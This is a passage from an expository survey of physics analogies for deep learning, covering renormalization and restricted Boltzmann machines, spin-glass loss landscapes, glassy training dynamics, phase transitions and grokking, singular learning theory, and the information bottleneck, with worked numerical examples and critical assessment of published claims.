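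Researchers have worked out how the limit depends on the scaling, the nonlinearity and the starting weights, so they know unusually well where the analogy fails. This makes the analogy a dependable source of designs, though it poorly describes the residual networks most people use.

Even if a residual network matched a differential equation perfectly, the equation would explain only part of what the network does. The match would guarantee, for instance, that two different lists of activations never become identical in passing through the blocks. But f is a trained network, and writing du/dt = f(u) does not show what f's units respond to.

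## Deep networks and the renormalization group

Physicists use the renormalization group to discard detail systematically, and some of them think deep networks do something similar. Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, give the example that one can still recognise a cat in a very blurred picture as an animal, but perhaps not tell it from a dog. A network might likewise process fine detail in its early layers and coarser features in later ones. This analogy concerns which details of the input the layers keep, which a differential equation describing how activations change from layer to layer may not show.

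### Summing out every second spin

The method is easiest to follow in the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Each atom has a spin s, which is either +1 (up) or −1 (down), and neighbouring spins tend to agree. In a one-dimensional chain, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K(s1s2 + s2s3 + s3s4 + …)),

where the coupling K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. In a long chain with K = 1, neighbours agree 88% of the time.

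To coarse-grain the chain, a physicist keeps every second spin and adds up the probabilities over all values of the others. The spin s2 appears only in the factor exp(K·s2(s1 + s3)). Adding the cases s2 = 1 and s2 = −1 gives 2cosh(2K) if s1 and s3 agree, and 2 if they don't. A direct coupling K′ between s1 and s3 would favour agreement by the same factor if e^(2K′) = cosh(2K), which is equivalent to

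tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain with a weaker coupling. If K starts at 1, it falls to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. After the first step, neighbours agree 79% of the time, as often as spins two places apart did in the original chain. The renormalization group is the method of repeating such steps and following how the couplings change. Here it shows that spins far apart in the chain are almost independent.

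On a two-dimensional grid, physicists can replace each block of two by two spins with a single spin, for instance by majority. The new spins also interact with more distant ones, so the new coupling is only an approximation. Taylor (2023), in *A Deep Dive into the Connections*, a bachelor's thesis at Caltech, uses a formula by Maris and Kadanoff:

K′ = 0.401 · ln cosh(4K).

Starting from 0.408, K falls to 0.39, 0.37 and 0.33, but starting from 0.46 it rises to 0.47, 0.49 and 0.51. The critical point, at about 0.44, separates the two cases and is where the magnet changes from disorder to order. There, K stays the same and the pattern of spins looks similar at every scale, while on either side each step moves K further from the critical point. Physicists call quantities that grow under these steps relevant and those that shrink irrelevant. Materials with very different atoms can behave alike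 near their critical points because the differences between them are irrelevant in this sense.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines

The best-known comparison concerns the restricted Boltzmann machine, or RBM, a network from an earlier period of deep learning. It has a layer of visible units v, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h. Every unit is +1 or −1, and connections run only between the layers. The machine assigns each combination of values an energy,

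E(v, h) = −(Σ wij vi hj + Σ bj hj + Σ ci vi),

and a probability proportional to e^(−E). If the visible units are fixed, hidden unit j is +1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2(Σi wij vi + bj))).

Suppose one hidden unit has a weight of 1.34 to each of two visible units, and there are no biases. If both visible units are +1, the hidden unit is +1 99.5% of the time. If they differ, the hidden unit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Summing over the hidden unit is the same calculation as removing s2 from the chain, and it leaves a coupling of 1 between the visible units. A hidden unit can thus produce a correlation between visible units that have no direct connection.

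Training needs no labels. It adjusts the weights to bring the machine's distribution p(v) close to the distribution of the data, P(v), by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P(v) log(P(v)/p(v)),

which is zero only if the two are identical. Each step increases a weight if its two units agree more often on real data than on data the machine generates. Researchers then use the hidden values as data for a second RBM, and so on, which produces a deep network.

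### The exact mapping

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, compare these machines with a version of renormalization that Kadanoff developed for cases with no exact solution. Let the probability of a spin arrangement v be proportional to e^(−H(v)). Kadanoff introduced a smaller set of spins h and a function T(v, h) that links them to the original ones. Adding up over the original spins defines a new function for the coarse ones:

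e^(−H′(h)) = Σv e^(T(v, h) − H(v)).

In an RBM, the hidden units have a distribution of their own, proportional to

Σv e^(−E(v, h)).

Mehta and Schwab define T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h). Then T − H equals −E, so the two sums are equal and the hidden units have exactly the same distribution as Kadanoff's coarse spins.

The mapping also shows when the coarse-graining is exact. This requires the trace condition,

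Σh e^(T(v, h)) = 1 for every v.

Under Mehta and Schwab's definition of T, the condition means that summing e^(−E) over the hidden units gives e^(−H(v)), so the machine reproduces the data distribution exactly.

All of this follows from the definitions. Mehta and Schwab note that the form of E doesn't matter. The mapping therefore holds for any Boltzmann machine, including one with random weights.

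### The objection and the reply

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, reject the connection with unsupervised learning. Their definition of renormalization requires coarse-graining to preserve the form of H and change only its parameters, as in the chain. They treat renormalization as a special case of extracting the wanted information from data and discarding the rest, but an RBM's training doesn't specify which information is wanted.

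They also objected, on technical grounds, that Kadanoff's method chooses T to preserve the free energy, a single number that very different distributions can share. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of all the factors e^(−H). Suppose the factors for a single spin are 3 for up and 1 for down, and a model assigns 1 to up and 3 to down. The free energy is −ln 4 in both cases, although the probabilities are reversed.

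Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agree that preserving the free energy is not enough, and note that Kadanoff and his collaborators had already said so in 1976. The mapping's exact case relies on the trace condition, which is stronger because it must hold for each arrangement separately. In the single-spin example, the sum in the condition would be 1/3 for up and 3 for down, when both should be 1. Lin and colleagues' counterexample violates the condition in the same way. Schwab and Mehta suspect that a typo in their paper contributed to the misunderstanding by presenting the two requirements as equivalent.

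This answers the technical objection, but the comment explicitly leaves aside the other claims about networks and renormalization. Iso and colleagues connect the dispute to the broader question of what makes a feature relevant. Physicists discard short-range patterns because they are interested in large-scale behaviour, but someone interested in short-range patterns would keep them and discard the rest.

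### Does the mapping describe training?

A machine can satisfy the trace condition without coarse-graining anything. For example, a machine can model a ring of spins with K = 1 by placing a hidden unit between each pair of neighbours, with weights of 1.34 to both. Summing over the hidden units gives the original distribution exactly, so with a suitable constant in E the trace condition holds and training could not improve the machine. But there are as many hidden units as spins, and summing over the visible units shows that the hidden units also form a ring with K = 1. A step of renormalization would have halved the number of spins and reduced K to 0.66.

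Mehta and Schwab also describe a network that does remove every second spin from the chain. They built it by hand, and they acknowledge that it contains no information about half of the visible spins, because those spins are not connected to the hidden layer. It would model the data poorly, so training would tend to change it.

Their paper also points out that the two methods choose their parameters differently. Kadanoff's method compares free energies, while training an RBM reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two agree if an exact solution is available, which is rare. So the mapping passes the first of the five tests for analogies, since every term has a counterpart, but it does not predict which weights training will find. *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics* (2020) overstates the result by calling it a "very rigorous framework" for explaining how deep networks learn.

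Gong and Xia (2022), in *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group*, tried to fill the gap. They place their work in Fan and colleagues' category of mathematical and physical analysis. They claim to prove that training an ordinary deep network is equivalent to renormalizing the Ising chain. In their proof, a coupling they define for the network's outputs goes to zero during training, as K does when the chain is renormalized.

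However, they assume that the best value of every weight is zero. A network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input, so it has learned nothing about the chain. Their definition of the coupling also includes a function g(t), which they choose so that the coupling goes to zero. If g were zero throughout, a network with as many outputs as inputs, trained on a long chain with K = 1, would end with a coupling of about 1.74. The coupling goes to zero because of the choice of g, so this result doesn't show that networks extract large-scale features.

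### Tests on trained machines

To test whether trained RBMs coarse-grain, Mehta and Schwab trained a stack of them on two-dimensional Ising grids of 40 by 40 spins, with K = 0.408, slightly on the disordered side of the critical point. The layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. They multiplied the weight matrices of the layers below each hidden unit to find which spins it depended on. Most units depended on a compact block of neighbouring spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer. The network could reconstruct the main features of a grid from the 25 units in the top layer.

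The network was not given information about which spins were neighbours, so it must have learned this from the data. But Mehta and Schwab had added a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and they set it high enough to prevent units from connecting to everything. Each unit therefore had to connect to only a few spins, and neighbouring spins are the natural choice because they are the most strongly correlated. Mehta and Schwab also chose to give each layer a quarter as many units as the one below. We would expect renormalization to produce compact blocks, but other ways of compressing such data might produce them too.

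Iso and colleagues looked at temperature instead. They trained RBMs on 25,000 ten-by-ten grids of spins at 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. They passed grids to the hidden layer and back repeatedly, and used a second network to estimate the temperature of the results. The estimated temperature moved towards the critical value, 2.27, whereas renormalization moves the temperature away from it. This is good evidence against a simple equivalence, but it isn't a direct test of stacked layers, because each pass returned to a visible layer of the original size. Gong and Xia also mention *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) among the experiments that built on the mapping.

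Taylor made the most direct comparison, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024, 256 and 64 units and 20,000 grids of 64 by 64 spins at each of eight couplings. The network's blocks were similar in size to those of renormalization, allowing for each unit having roughly one block with positive weights and another with negative weights. Almost all blocks were compact in the first layer, but only about half were compact in the second and a quarter in the third.

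Taylor then treated the hidden units as spins and measured a critical exponent, ν. Near the critical temperature Tc, the correlation length, which is the distance over which spins tend to agree, grows as (T − Tc)^(−ν). In the two-dimensional Ising model, ν is exactly 1, so halving the distance to Tc doubles the correlation length. Renormalization should leave ν unchanged. The table compares the hidden layers with repeated block-averaging and with Ising grids that Taylor simulated directly.

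| Layer | ν in the RBM | ν after block-averaging | ν in simulated grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.174 | 0.983 | 1.178 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.969 | 1.452 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.972 | 1.933 |

In the third layer, the correlation length was close to zero at every temperature. The first layer seems to match the simulation, but Taylor warns that its data points did not follow the fitted curve well.

The RBM column makes the comparison look more conclusive than it is. The simulated grids should also have an exponent near 1, but their exponent drifts almost as far in the other direction, perhaps because an eight-by-eight grid of spins is too small. The block-averaging figures are also uncertain, since another chapter of the thesis reports 0.999, 0.93 and 0.857 for the first three steps.

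Noise may also contribute. An RBM chooses its hidden values at random, and Taylor tested a similar rule for block spins, in which a block with average spin s becomes +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ws)). With w = 20, ν was 0.999 after one step. With w = 1, even a block of four +1 spins becomes −1 in 27% of cases, and ν fell to 0. Taylor concludes that the qualitative resemblance is strong but that the numbers don't establish an equivalence. This conclusion is fair, but it rests on one undergraduate thesis, and the experiments need repeating with larger grids and without the penalty on the weights.

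### Renormalization as a theory and as a task

Theorists also apply the renormalization group to networks that have no connection to magnets. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) follows how the distribution of the numbers entering the units changes as layers are added. At each layer, it sums over the values in the previous one, much as a physicist sums over every second spin. It calls the resulting change "representation group flow".

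*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) turns to universality in learning and to scaling laws. These are more promising subjects for the renormalization group than the features of a single network, because physicists developed it to explain why different systems follow the same power laws. A successful theory of this kind could explain why the loss falls at a particular rate as the dataset grows.

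Other researchers train networks to carry out renormalization, as in *Neural Network Renormalization Group* (2018). *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) describes a reversible network, built in levels, that finds independent large-scale variables in the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, and speeds up simulations. The network's designers chose its levels and training goal with renormalization in mind. Its success shows that a network can learn to renormalize the Ising model, but it isn't evidence that a network trained to recognise cats also carries out renormalization.

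## Spin glasses, energy landscapes and phase transitions

Neighbouring spins in the Ising model tend to agree, and in a cold magnet they can all do so at once. A spin glass is a magnet with conflicting interactions, in which some pairs of spins have a lower energy when they agree and others when they differ. Three spins are enough for a conflict. Let

E = −(s1s2 + s2s3 − s1s3),

so that the energy is lowest if s1 agrees with s2, s2 agrees with s3, and s1 differs from s3. No arrangement meets all three conditions. Six of the eight arrangements break one condition and have an energy of −1, and the other two break all three and have an energy of 3. With thousands of spins and random interactions, a huge number of arrangements can be local minima, which no small change improves. If a physicist cools such a system quickly, it usually gets stuck well above its lowest energy.

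Training a neural network resembles the physics of a spin glass if we treat the loss as the energy and the weights as the spins. Each training example is a constraint, and a change to the weights that corrects the answer to one example may make the answer to another worse. Yet large networks that start from different random weights usually reach similarly low losses, and researchers have used spin glasses to try to explain why.

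### The spin-glass argument

*The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) writes the output of a ReLU network as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path whose units are all active contributes its input multiplied by the weights along the path. In the absolute-difference network at (3, 1), the two paths through h1 contribute 3 · 1 · 1 and 1 · (−1) · 1, for a total of 2. The paths through h2 contribute nothing because h2 is off.

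If the network has H layers of weights, every term contains a product of H weights. So does the energy of a spherical spin glass,

E = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X(i1, …, iH) · w(i1) · … · w(iH),

where the X are independent random numbers, Λ is the number of spins, and the spins can take any values whose squares average 1. Choromanska and colleagues need several assumptions to turn a network's loss into this formula. The small network already breaks most of them.

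| Assumption | The absolute-difference network |
|---|---|
| Every path has its own independent, normally distributed input | x1 feeds two paths and has the same value in both |
| Every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input | Both paths through h1 are active exactly when x1 is larger than x2 |
| A few distinct weights would be enough (redundancy) | True, since every weight is 1 or −1 |
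| Every possible product of distinct weights appears about equally often (uniformity) | No path has −1 as its second weight |
| The average squared weight is fixed | A training step that raises an output weight from 0.5 to 0.9 changes it |

Given the formula, they can use theorems that Auffinger and colleagues proved about the critical points of spin glasses, where the energy has no slope in any direction. A critical point may be a local minimum or a saddle, from which the energy falls in some directions and rises in others. When Λ is large, almost all critical points with energies above −Λ · 2√((H−1)/H) are saddles with many downward directions, so gradient descent can leave them. Local minima occur only in a band below that level. With H = 3, the band runs from about −1.657Λ to −1.633Λ, so all the minima are nearly as good as the best one. The minima are also extremely numerous, and for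 Λ = 1,000 the expected number of critical points of all kinds is about 10^150.

A crude calculation gives some intuition for why poor minima are rare. If the energy at a critical point were equally likely to curve up or down in each of 100 directions, independently of the others, the chance of it curving up in all of them, as it does at a minimum, would be 1 in 2^100.

The theory predicts that large networks will reach similar losses from different starting weights, while small ones will sometimes end in poor minima. It also predicts that finding the lowest minimum takes exponentially long. Choromanska and colleagues add that this hardly matters, because the lowest training loss often goes with overfitting.

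To test the theory, they trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes on small images of handwritten digits. As the hidden layer grew from 25 to 500 units, the final losses became more alike, as they did in simulated spin glasses. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 to 0.41, so a slightly lower training loss became a weaker predictor of performance on new images.

The results match the prediction but are weak evidence for the theory. These networks had a single hidden layer, so H is 2. A spherical spin glass with H = 2 has only one pair of minima, w and −w, and they have the same energy. The formula therefore can't account for the poor minima of the small networks. The labels also drop out of the formula or become part of a constant, so it applies just as well to a network trained on shuffled labels. Even if the assumptions held, the formula would contain no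 information about what a network had learned.

### Attempts to remove the assumptions

Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, called their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked which of them could be dropped. Kawaguchi partly answered this in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*. He proved, without unrealistic assumptions, that every local minimum is a global one for linear networks trained on squared error. His result for nonlinear networks still relies on the independence assumption.

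Kawaguchi also showed that depth makes some saddles harder to leave. A chain of two weights with the loss (ab − 1)² has no slope at a = b = 0, but the loss curves downwards if a and b grow together. With three weights and the loss (abc − 1)², there is neither slope nor curvature at zero. Gradient descent that starts near this point moves away very slowly, although there is no local minimum to trap it.

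*The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) removed the restriction to ReLU units but described the remaining assumptions as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has stopped deriving explicit links between networks and spin glasses, and instead uses objects like spin glasses as manageable examples of complicated surfaces on which to study gradient descent.

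Huang and Deng write that the assumptions of independence and redundancy "remain unverified for practical architectures". But the independence assumption is false in any fully connected network with more than one hidden unit, because each input feeds several paths. The theory could still give correct answers if the dependence does not matter, but someone would have to show that.

### Does training behave like a glass?

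A different test compares how the two systems change over time. Glasses age, meaning the longer a glass has been cooling, the longer it takes to change by a given amount. Ageing doesn't require barriers. Under gradient flow on the loss w⁴, w falls roughly as 1/√(8t), so at any late time t it takes another 3t for w to halve. On the loss w², halving always takes the same time. The loss w⁴ produces ageing because it gets so flat near its minimum.

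Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, measured this in four image classifiers with about 60,000 to 300 million weights. They recorded the average squared distance the weights travelled between a time tw and a later time tw + t:

Δ(tw, tw + t) = (1/M) Σ (wi(tw) − wi(tw + t))²,

where M is the number of weights. At first the loss hardly changed. It then fell slowly while the networks aged, much like a spherical spin glass with H = 3. But the spin glass stays trapped at a high energy and continues to age, whereas the networks' training loss approached zero. From then on, the weights drifted around at random near the bottom, and ageing stopped, apart from changes in the strength of the noise.

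Baity-Jesi and colleagues conclude that training slows because more and more directions become flat, not because the weights have to cross barriers. One of their networks, with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units, supports this because it aged even though similar networks are known to have no bad local minima if they are wide enough. With only 10 units in that layer, the loss levelled off above zero and the movement of the weights resembled that of a real glass. The glass analogy therefore works best for networks that are too small for their task, which developers usually avoid.

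Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, made a similar comparison with structural glasses such as window glass. In these materials, a particle rattles for a while in a cage formed by its neighbours before it escapes. Kerr Winter and Janssen trained about ten thousand networks and added artificial noise with a fixed temperature, because the noise of ordinary training differs too much from heat. They found ageing at low temperatures but no caging. The time the weights need to rearrange also did not become infinite at any temperature above zero, although theories of glass suggest it should.

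### Paths between minima

If minima were separate valleys, as in a spin glass, any path from one trained network to another would pass through networks with much higher loss. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) searched for paths that avoid such networks. They trained ten networks of each type from different starting weights, chose two, and placed a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between them. They then reduced the loss of each intermediate network by moving it only at right angles to the chain, so that it couldn't slide towards either end, and added more networks where the loss was high.

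On two collections of small photographs, they found paths along which the training loss stayed almost constant and the test error rose only slightly. The networks at the two ends of a path were different, since one misclassified at most 70% of the images that the other got wrong. Garipov and colleagues independently found such paths in the same year.

The absolute-difference network suggests why spare units help. Swapping h1 and h2 produces a second perfect network. Halfway along the straight line between the two, all the weights into the hidden units are zero, so the output is always 0 and the squared error at (3, 1) is 4. With only two hidden units, every path between these networks passes through some error. But suppose there is a third hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero:

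1. Change the weights into the spare unit until they match those into h1. The output stays the same because the spare unit doesn't affect it.
2. Gradually move the outgoing weight from h1 to the spare unit. The output stays the same because both units compute the same thing.
3. h1 is now spare, so turn it into a copy of h2 in the same way, and then turn h2 into a copy of the original h1.

The two units have swapped places, and the error has stayed at zero throughout. Ballard and colleagues, whom Draxler and colleagues cite, similarly found high barriers in a network with three hidden units, and the barriers disappeared when they added more units.

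It is less well established that minima are connected in general. *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) calls connectivity an empirical claim about the solutions that training finds, not about all minima. According to Huang and Deng, Nguyen proved that all global minima are connected in sufficiently large networks with piecewise-linear units. But *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) constructs a network with more parameters than it needs whose best solutions are not all joined by low-loss paths. Presumably both results hold because they require different amounts of spare capacity. In experiments, *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) also found poor connections at some widths and batch sizes.

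Paths between minima can be simple when the network has enough spare capacity. *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* (2024) joins typical minima with two straight segments. Huang and Deng describe work by Ainsworth and colleagues, who reordered the hidden units of one network to match those of another and then found almost no barrier along the straight line between the two. However, *Model Merging* (2026) notes that parts of the theory do not extend to arbitrary deep networks.

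These paths undermine the spin-glass explanation. The model correctly predicted that separately trained networks would have similar losses. However, the barriers between a typical minimum and the lowest one grow with the size of the system in the spin glass, while researchers find almost no barriers in large networks.

### What makes a change a phase transition?

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a large-scale property, such as density or magnetisation, when a control parameter such as temperature crosses a threshold. Strictly speaking, it is abrupt only in the limit of infinite size. Suppose a system of N particles can be in state A or state B, and the probability of B is

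1 / (1 + e^(−Nx)),

where x is the distance of the control parameter from its threshold. With 10 particles, the probability rises from 10% to 90% as x goes from −0.22 to 0.22. With 1,000 particles, this takes only the range from −0.0022 to 0.0022. Anyone who claims a phase transition in a network should therefore name the control parameter and show that the change gets sharper as the system grows.

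Linear regression passes this test. If a model with p parameters learns from n noisy examples with normally distributed features, the noise adds an average error of p/(n − p − 1) times the noise variance. With 100 examples, this factor is about 1 for 50 parameters, 10 for 90 parameters and 98 for 98 parameters. In the limit of large n and p, it becomes infinite exactly where p/n reaches 1. Huang and Deng report that deep networks often show a similar peak in test error near the size at which they can first fit all their training data, but that no complete theory explains it.

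Kerr Winter and Janssen measured two changes of this kind in networks trained on 60,000 images of digits. At about 0.18 weights per image, the final training loss fell from around 10⁻² to around 10⁻¹⁰. They compare this to jamming, in which freely moving grains lock together as they become more crowded. The other change occurred when they raised the penalty on large weights above a strength of about 0.03, which left only one minimum, a network with all its weights at zero. Both thresholds have a clear control parameter. But the largest network had only 34,522 weights and the dataset stayed the same size, so the experiments do not show what happens in a large-size limit.

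### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to complete tables of arithmetic operations. One network answered nearly all its training examples correctly within a thousand steps, but took almost a million to do as well on examples it hadn't seen. This late and sudden generalisation is called grokking, and many people have described it as a phase transition.

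A sudden rise in accuracy is poor evidence for a phase transition. Accuracy can jump from 0 to 100% while the scores of the possible answers change at a steady rate, if the right answer's score starts below that of its strongest rival and overtakes it at about the same time for every unseen example. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what one network with a sudden rise in accuracy computes and found that the mechanism developed gradually, well before accuracy on new examples rose.

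A long delay doesn't require a transition either. Under gradient flow, the product of two weights described earlier gets halfway to its target of 1 at time 2.3 if it starts at 0.01, and at time 4.6 if it starts at 0.0001. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2 in both cases. It looks more sudden after the longer delay only because it is short relative to the time before it. If time were measured in units of the delay, the rise would become a sharp threshold as the starting weights approached zero.

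*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) makes a more exact claim. It calculates the states in which large two-layer networks end up after long, noisy training, and finds a change like the one from water to ice, with two distinct states on either side of a threshold. The term "phase transition" is therefore justified for those models. But the theory describes how the final state depends on settings such as the amount of data, while grokking was originally observed over time within one training run. A network might stay in the less stable state for a long time before it switches, as water can stay liquid below its freezing point, but an accuracy curve alone can't show that this has happened.

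### From lazy to rich learning

A network's internal representations hardly change in lazy training, because the weights move so little, but they change considerably in rich training. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed that grokking happens when a network starts out lazy and becomes rich later. The change from lazy to rich training need not have a sharp threshold, as a small model shows.

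Let y = (a² − b²)x, start both weights at α, and train the model until a² − b² = 1. Gradient flow keeps the product ab constant, so the final value of a is exactly

a² = (1 + √(1 + 4α⁴)) / 2.

| Starting weight α | Final a | Change in a |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.025 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 1.272 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 1.00005 | 900% |

The model is lazy when α is large and rich when α is small, but the formula is smooth, with no threshold between the two. Simon and colleagues therefore list lazy and rich learning among the theory's simplifying limits, alongside infinite width and depth.

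Huang and Deng compare the change to symmetry breaking, because hidden units that begin as statistically identical can take on different roles. They add that the network keeps its exact symmetry, since swapping the units still doesn't affect the output. They think that both whether there is a sharp transition and what one should measure to detect it depend on the model. So "phase transition" is a hypothesis to check for each model rather than an explanation of why networks learn features.

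### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. The theory measures how large a region around a solution has nearly the same loss. For example, the losses w² and w⁴ both have their minimum at w = 0, but w² is below 0.0001 for w between −0.01 and 0.01, while w⁴ is below 0.0001 for w between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide.

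The important quantity is how quickly this room shrinks as the tolerance ε gets stricter. The width is 2ε^(1/2) for w² and 2ε^(1/4) for w⁴. In general, the volume V of parameters near a solution w* whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

apart from possible logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. With d parameters and a loss that curves upwards in every direction, it is d/2, and flat directions make it smaller. One can therefore think of 2λ as an effective number of parameters.

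The coefficient matters in Bayesian statistics, where one assigns probabilities to parameters given the data. With n examples, parameters whose average loss differs by less than about 1/n are hard to tell apart. The volume around a solution at that tolerance is about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of the region's total weight is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n,

where L is the average loss there. The region with the lowest F is the most probable. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 2, and another has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 20. Up to about 2,870 examples the simpler region is more probable, and beyond that the more accurate one is. The probability shifts from 10% to 90% within about 100 examples. If the coefficients are 20 and 200 instead, the threshold is near 38,000 examples, and the shift still takes only about 100. Relative to the amount of data, the change gets sharper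 as the models grow, so this is a phase transition in the physicists' sense. Its control parameter is the number of examples, not the number of training steps.

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ by letting the parameters wander randomly near w*, with a weak pull back towards it, and calculating

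λ ≈ (n / ln n) · (average loss while wandering − loss at w*).

If low-loss parameters are plentiful, the loss rises little during this process and the estimate is small. The formula gives the correct values of 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this estimate while training small language models. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then examined what the models could do in each stage. The models first learned which words tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases, and later developed attention heads that continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. The researchers could thus use the estimate to find changes in the models without specifying which abilities to look for. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and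 colleagues (2025) extended the measurements to the Pythia language models and found that the estimate correlates closely with how far one can compress a network, which supports interpreting it as a measure of complexity.

One reason for caution about the stages is that the theory describes Bayesian probabilities, and gradient descent doesn't sample parameters in proportion to them. A network in the middle of training is also usually not at a minimum, so the random wandering may find lower losses and produce a negative estimate, which is impossible for a volume exponent. The results depend on the size of the random steps and the strength of the pull towards w*. A plateau in the curve also doesn't show what the network has learned, so Hoogland and colleagues had to find the attention heads by other methods. Showing that those heads caused the change in behaviour would require intervening on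 them.

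## The information bottleneck

Lin and colleagues objected to the renormalization analogy because training a restricted Boltzmann machine does not specify which information in the data is relevant, whereas training a classifier does, because every example has a label. In the information bottleneck theory, information is therefore relevant if it helps predict the label, and a network can discard the rest. The theory's supporters claimed that networks discard the irrelevant information late in training, and that this is why networks generalise.

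### Bits, layers and the bottleneck

The entropy H of a variable is the average number of bits needed to identify its value. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = Σ p(x, y) log2( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ).

Suppose a network receives one of eight equally likely inputs, the whole numbers from −4 to 4 without 0, and has to output whether the number is positive. The input X has an entropy of 3 bits. Knowing the label Y leaves four equally likely inputs, or 2 bits of entropy, so I(X; Y) is 1 bit.

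Each layer calculates its activations from the previous layer alone, so it can lose information but never regain it. This is the data-processing inequality. For successive layers T1, T2 and so on,

H(X) ≥ I(X; T1) ≥ I(X; T2) ≥ …
I(X; Y) ≥ I(T1; Y) ≥ I(T2; Y) ≥ …

If the first layer kept only the absolute value of the input, for example, no later layer could work out the sign.

The bottleneck objective is to find a representation T that minimises

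I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y),

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth. The table uses β = 2.

| What T keeps | I(X; T) | I(T; Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number itself | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Its absolute value | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Its sign | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sign is the best choice because it contains all the input's information about the label and nothing else. If β were below 1, the penalty for keeping a bit about the label would outweigh the benefit, and it would be best to keep nothing.

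### Fitting, then compression

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) took up Mehta and Schwab's work on renormalization and proposed judging every layer of a network by this objective. They wrote that compression is "necessary for generalization", based on a limit on how far the label information measured on n training examples can exceed the true amount. The limit grows in proportion to K/√n, where K is about 2^I(X; T). Each extra bit that a layer keeps about the input doubles the limit, and it takes four times as many examples to compensate. Because the limit describes the worst case, compression is necessary for a good guarantee, but a layer that keeps more information may still generalize well.

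In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that networks compress without being explicitly trained to. They trained small networks of tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, to sort 4,096 patterns of twelve binary inputs into two classes. To estimate the information, they divided the tanh range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each activation fell into. They did this for 50 sets of random starting weights.

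In the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand passes, they lost information about the input, although nothing in the loss rewarded this. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed this compression was largely why deep networks did not overfit.

They attributed the compression to noise in training. Early on, the gradients of different batches were mostly similar. After about 350 passes, the differences between batches became much larger than the average gradient, so the weights moved almost at random. They argued that this makes the weights as random as they can be while keeping the training error low, which minimises the information kept about the input.

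They used the same mechanism to explain why depth helps. Compression by random wandering should take time that grows exponentially with the amount of information removed. Removing 6 units in one layer would take time proportional to e⁶, or about 403, while six layers that remove one unit each would need only 6e, or about 16. In their experiments, a network with six hidden layers captured all the label information within 400 passes, while one with a single hidden layer had not done so after 10,000.

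Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby cautioned that the two phases still needed to be verified on larger problems. They also found that when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers lost information about the label during the compression phase. They blamed this overfitting largely on compression.

### Saturation and bins

The eight-number example shows how the measurement alone can produce both phases. A single unit computes tanh(wx), and we sort its activations into bins of width 0.25. The table lists the activations for the positive inputs; the negative inputs give the same values with a minus sign.

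| Weight w | Activations for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Bins filled | Measured information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.25 | 0.24, 0.46, 0.64, 0.76 | 8 | 3 bits |
| 2 | 0.964, then three above 0.999 | 2 | 1 bit |

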